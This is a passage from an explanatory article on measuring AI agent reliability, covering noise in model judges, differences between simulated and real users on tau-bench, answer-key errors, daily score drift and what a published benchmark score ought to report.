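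Koc and colleagues also had the judge grade the same 40 submissions repeatedly, and its verdict varied on six of them. Some of Astra's mixed cases may therefore reflect changes in the judge's verdict rather than in the agent's work. The judge was also one of the twelve models compared, so a judge from another company would have been a useful check on its grades.

A developer can measure this noise without rerunning the agent by grading each saved run several times. If the judge's errors are random, taking the majority of three verdicts cuts a 5% error rate to 0.7% and raises the perfect agent's pass^8 from 66% to 94%. Regrading doesn't help if the judge misreads a criterion the same way every time. A developer can find that error only by comparing the judge's verdicts with those of people or a different judge.

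### One judge or several

It is harder for judges to rate how pleasant or efficient a conversation was. In *PrefIx*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how well agents adapt to users' preferences, such as how often a user wants to confirm an action. Four models rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on seven aspects of the user's experience and on how well the agent followed the preference.

Here the intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between conversations rather than from the judges. For a single judge it ranged from 0.49 to 0.58, so about half of the variance in one judge's ratings was unrelated to the quality of the conversations. For the average of all four judges, it ranged from 0.80 to 0.85.

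Li, Chen and colleagues take the higher figures as support for using several judges. Averaging does remove much of the individual judges' error, but the increase follows from arithmetic. If one judge has an intraclass correlation of r, the average of k judges has

kr/[1 + (k − 1)r]

With r = 0.5 and k = 4, the formula gives 0.8. This figure measures agreement among the judges, so it would be just as high if all four liked long, polite answers more than users do.

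In a small human check of the model judges, five volunteers rated 20 conversations. The rank correlation between the volunteers' average ratings and the judges' ranged from 0.52 to 0.78, depending on the aspect rated. That supports using the judges to compare many conversations, but it is weak evidence for claims about small differences between two agents.

Each judge was very consistent with itself. When the researchers repeated the ratings 20 times on five conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same ratings every time, and the other three judges varied by about 2% or less on average. A developer who used only one of these judges would see stable ratings and not know that another judge would disagree.

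### Simulated users and real people

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 by simulated users. Both groups asked an assistant for help planning a trip, a meal, a gift or a course of study. Simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts, while people tended to work step by step. The two groups also differed in their engagement, language, feedback and awareness of false information, but they found the assistant about equally useful.

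People talked to models from several companies and had 79 different tasks, whereas simulated users talked only to GPT models and had 22. Some of the differences between the two groups may come from the assistants or the tasks.

A later study on τ-bench held both of these fixed. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in all 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and compared them with 31 models in the same role. The table shows how GPT-4o differed from the human customers.

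| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also gave more details at once than real people did. A person might ask for help with a return under the name Sarah, while a model would add an email address, an order number and a date. When the agent made a mistake, people were more likely to complain, while models tended to try another approach politely.

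These habits make the agent's job easier. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but it did better with most general-purpose models simulating them, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. It did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate people than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following the instructions rather than to greater realism, so a simulator isn't necessarily better because the agent succeeds less often with it.

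Success rates also differ between groups of people. The researchers had three groups do the same tasks, sorted the tasks by difficulty, and averaged the gaps in success rate at each level. The average gap between the groups was 8.1 points. GPT-4o's gap from people was 9.6 points, even though it behaved very differently from them, and GPT-5.1's was 17.2 points. A simulator can therefore get the success rate roughly right while testing the agent on conversations that customers would seldom have.

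Simulated users are a particular problem for measuring consistency. Zhou and colleagues found them too uniform in style, so repeated runs with one of them probably understate how much an agent's results would vary with real customers.

The choice of simulator also matters when comparing scores from different tests. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. They could not tell whether the newer model was better at the role or had seen the benchmark in training.

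They also report that simulated users underestimate an agent's success on the hardest tasks. On tasks that the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American users. Some of that gap would probably have appeared in another round of simulation too, because tasks chosen for five failures include some on which the agent was just unlucky. On tasks with three simulated successes out of five, the success rate with people was only 39.0%. Each of these groups had just three tasks, so a different selection could easily shift the averages.

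Simulated users are even less convincing as a source of ratings. People in Zhou and colleagues' study filled in a short survey after each conversation, and GPT-5.1 answered the same questions about the same conversations. On scales with three to five options, GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points higher than people did for seeming human and 0.83 points higher on whether the user would come back. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the task was complete.

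τ-bench's own grades didn't match people's opinions either. People considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark failed. In the conversations it passed, they reported no success or only partial success 33% of the time. They were about as likely to be satisfied with the outcome whether the benchmark passed the agent or not.

Both the users' ratings and the benchmark's grade can be wrong. Users can't see the database, so they may believe the agent filed a refund when it didn't. The benchmark's answer key can contain errors. The two can also disagree when an agent correctly refuses a request, because the benchmark passes the agent but the user may call the refusal a failure. This mismatch is still a good reason to publish the grade and the ratings separately.

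Simulated users are hard to fix by prompting. Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions on 50 tasks to make it behave more like the people they had observed. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and its success rates moved further from theirs.

*UserProxyBench* (2026) instead checks whether a simulated user follows its own instructions, and scores this separately from the agent's work. It reports that the simulated user's most common failure hardly affects the agent's score, so a developer who looks only at that score would miss it. However, a simulated user can follow every instruction and still not resemble a customer.

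Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then running a smaller set of easy and hard tasks in each domain with real people as the users. The published results should state whether the agents rank in the same order with real users as with simulated ones. A company should choose the smaller set from the requests its customers make most often.

### Errors in the test itself

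In an audit, Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. To see how much the errors mattered, Rabanser and colleagues compared their agents' results on the full set with those on the remaining 26.

Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy considerably for all agents. Predictability and safety improved for almost all of them, with the clearest gain in calibration. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

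The result for consistency makes sense, because a wrong answer key can make an agent look more consistent than it is. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on each of the 26 good tasks, and wrong keys make it fail the other 24 in every run. Its accuracy on all 50 tasks is 42% and its outcome consistency is 0.67. Without the faulty tasks, its accuracy rises to 80% but its outcome consistency falls to 0.36. The real errors were more varied. Some were ambiguous instructions, which could instead make results less consistent.

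Removing bad tasks also makes the average less precise. For an agent with Astra's variance split and five runs per task, the standard error is 5.7 points on 50 tasks and 7.9 on 26. The smaller set is still the better test, because a precise score is of little use if the answers used for grading are wrong. But a difference of two or three points on 26 tasks, like that between the leading agents on Princeton's tracker, is too small to establish which agent is better.

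### Scores that change from day to day

Scores can also go out of date as providers change their models. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that costs less than $50 to run and can be repeated every day. Its problems, about 100 in all, are short and include naming a bird in a photograph, decoding a word and reading a transit map. The models have no tools and get one attempt at each problem, so the test evaluates models rather than agents.

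Between 17 and 31 August 2026, every model's score changed from day to day, and some models changed rank. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 72%. Sol was ahead on 17 August, but GPT-5.5 was ahead on 23 and 26 August. No model's score rose or fell steadily. The researchers suggest that changes by the providers may explain some of the variation.

Chance could also explain much of it. Each daily score comes from one attempt per problem, so it mixes any real change in the model with ordinary variation between runs. If the within-task variance were the same as Astra's, the day-to-day standard deviation would be 3.0 points for a score on 100 problems and 4.2 points for the difference between two models. GPT-5.5 would then beat Sol on about four days in ten even if neither model changed. With half the within-task variance, it would still beat Sol on more than a third of days.

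In an earlier trial, Sol's score dropped slightly between 26 and 27 July, and on 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the model. This case is more suggestive, but a slight drop on one day is weak evidence, even with an announcement soon after. Larger changes are easier to detect. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June.

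A developer could separate the two causes by running every problem several times on each test day. If the daily averages differ by more than the variation within each day would produce, something has changed. Including a model that runs on the developer's own computer and never changes would also help. If its scores change too, the cause is probably in the test.

### What a published score should state

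Readers need to know how much of a score each source of variation could explain. For an agent with Astra's figures, tested in a single setting, a useful statement would include the following.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| What was tested | Model and harness versions, effort level and temperature |
| Size of the test | 100 tasks, three runs each, with the dates |
| Average success | Pass@1 of 62.5%, standard error 4.2 points |
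| Repeated success | Pass^3 of 48.8%, standard error 5.0 points |
| Success at least once | Pass@3 of 75.1%, standard error 4.3 points |
| Users | The model that played the user, and results from a smaller test with people |
| Grading | How often the judge agreed with people on whole tasks, and how often its verdict changed on regrading |
| Task errors | Who checked the answer keys, and how many tasks they removed |

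The statement should also define success, because a stricter definition can change pass^3 more than a better model does. If the publisher claims that one agent beats another, it should give the paired difference and its confidence interval. A company with a minimum requirement, such as 90% success, should compare it with the lower end of the score's confidence interval, not the average.

The most useful addition would be a file with the number of successes on each task. Readers could then calculate pass^k for any k up to the number of runs, split the variance and make paired comparisons with other agents. The file needn't contain the tasks, so a benchmark's owner can publish it without giving future models the answers.
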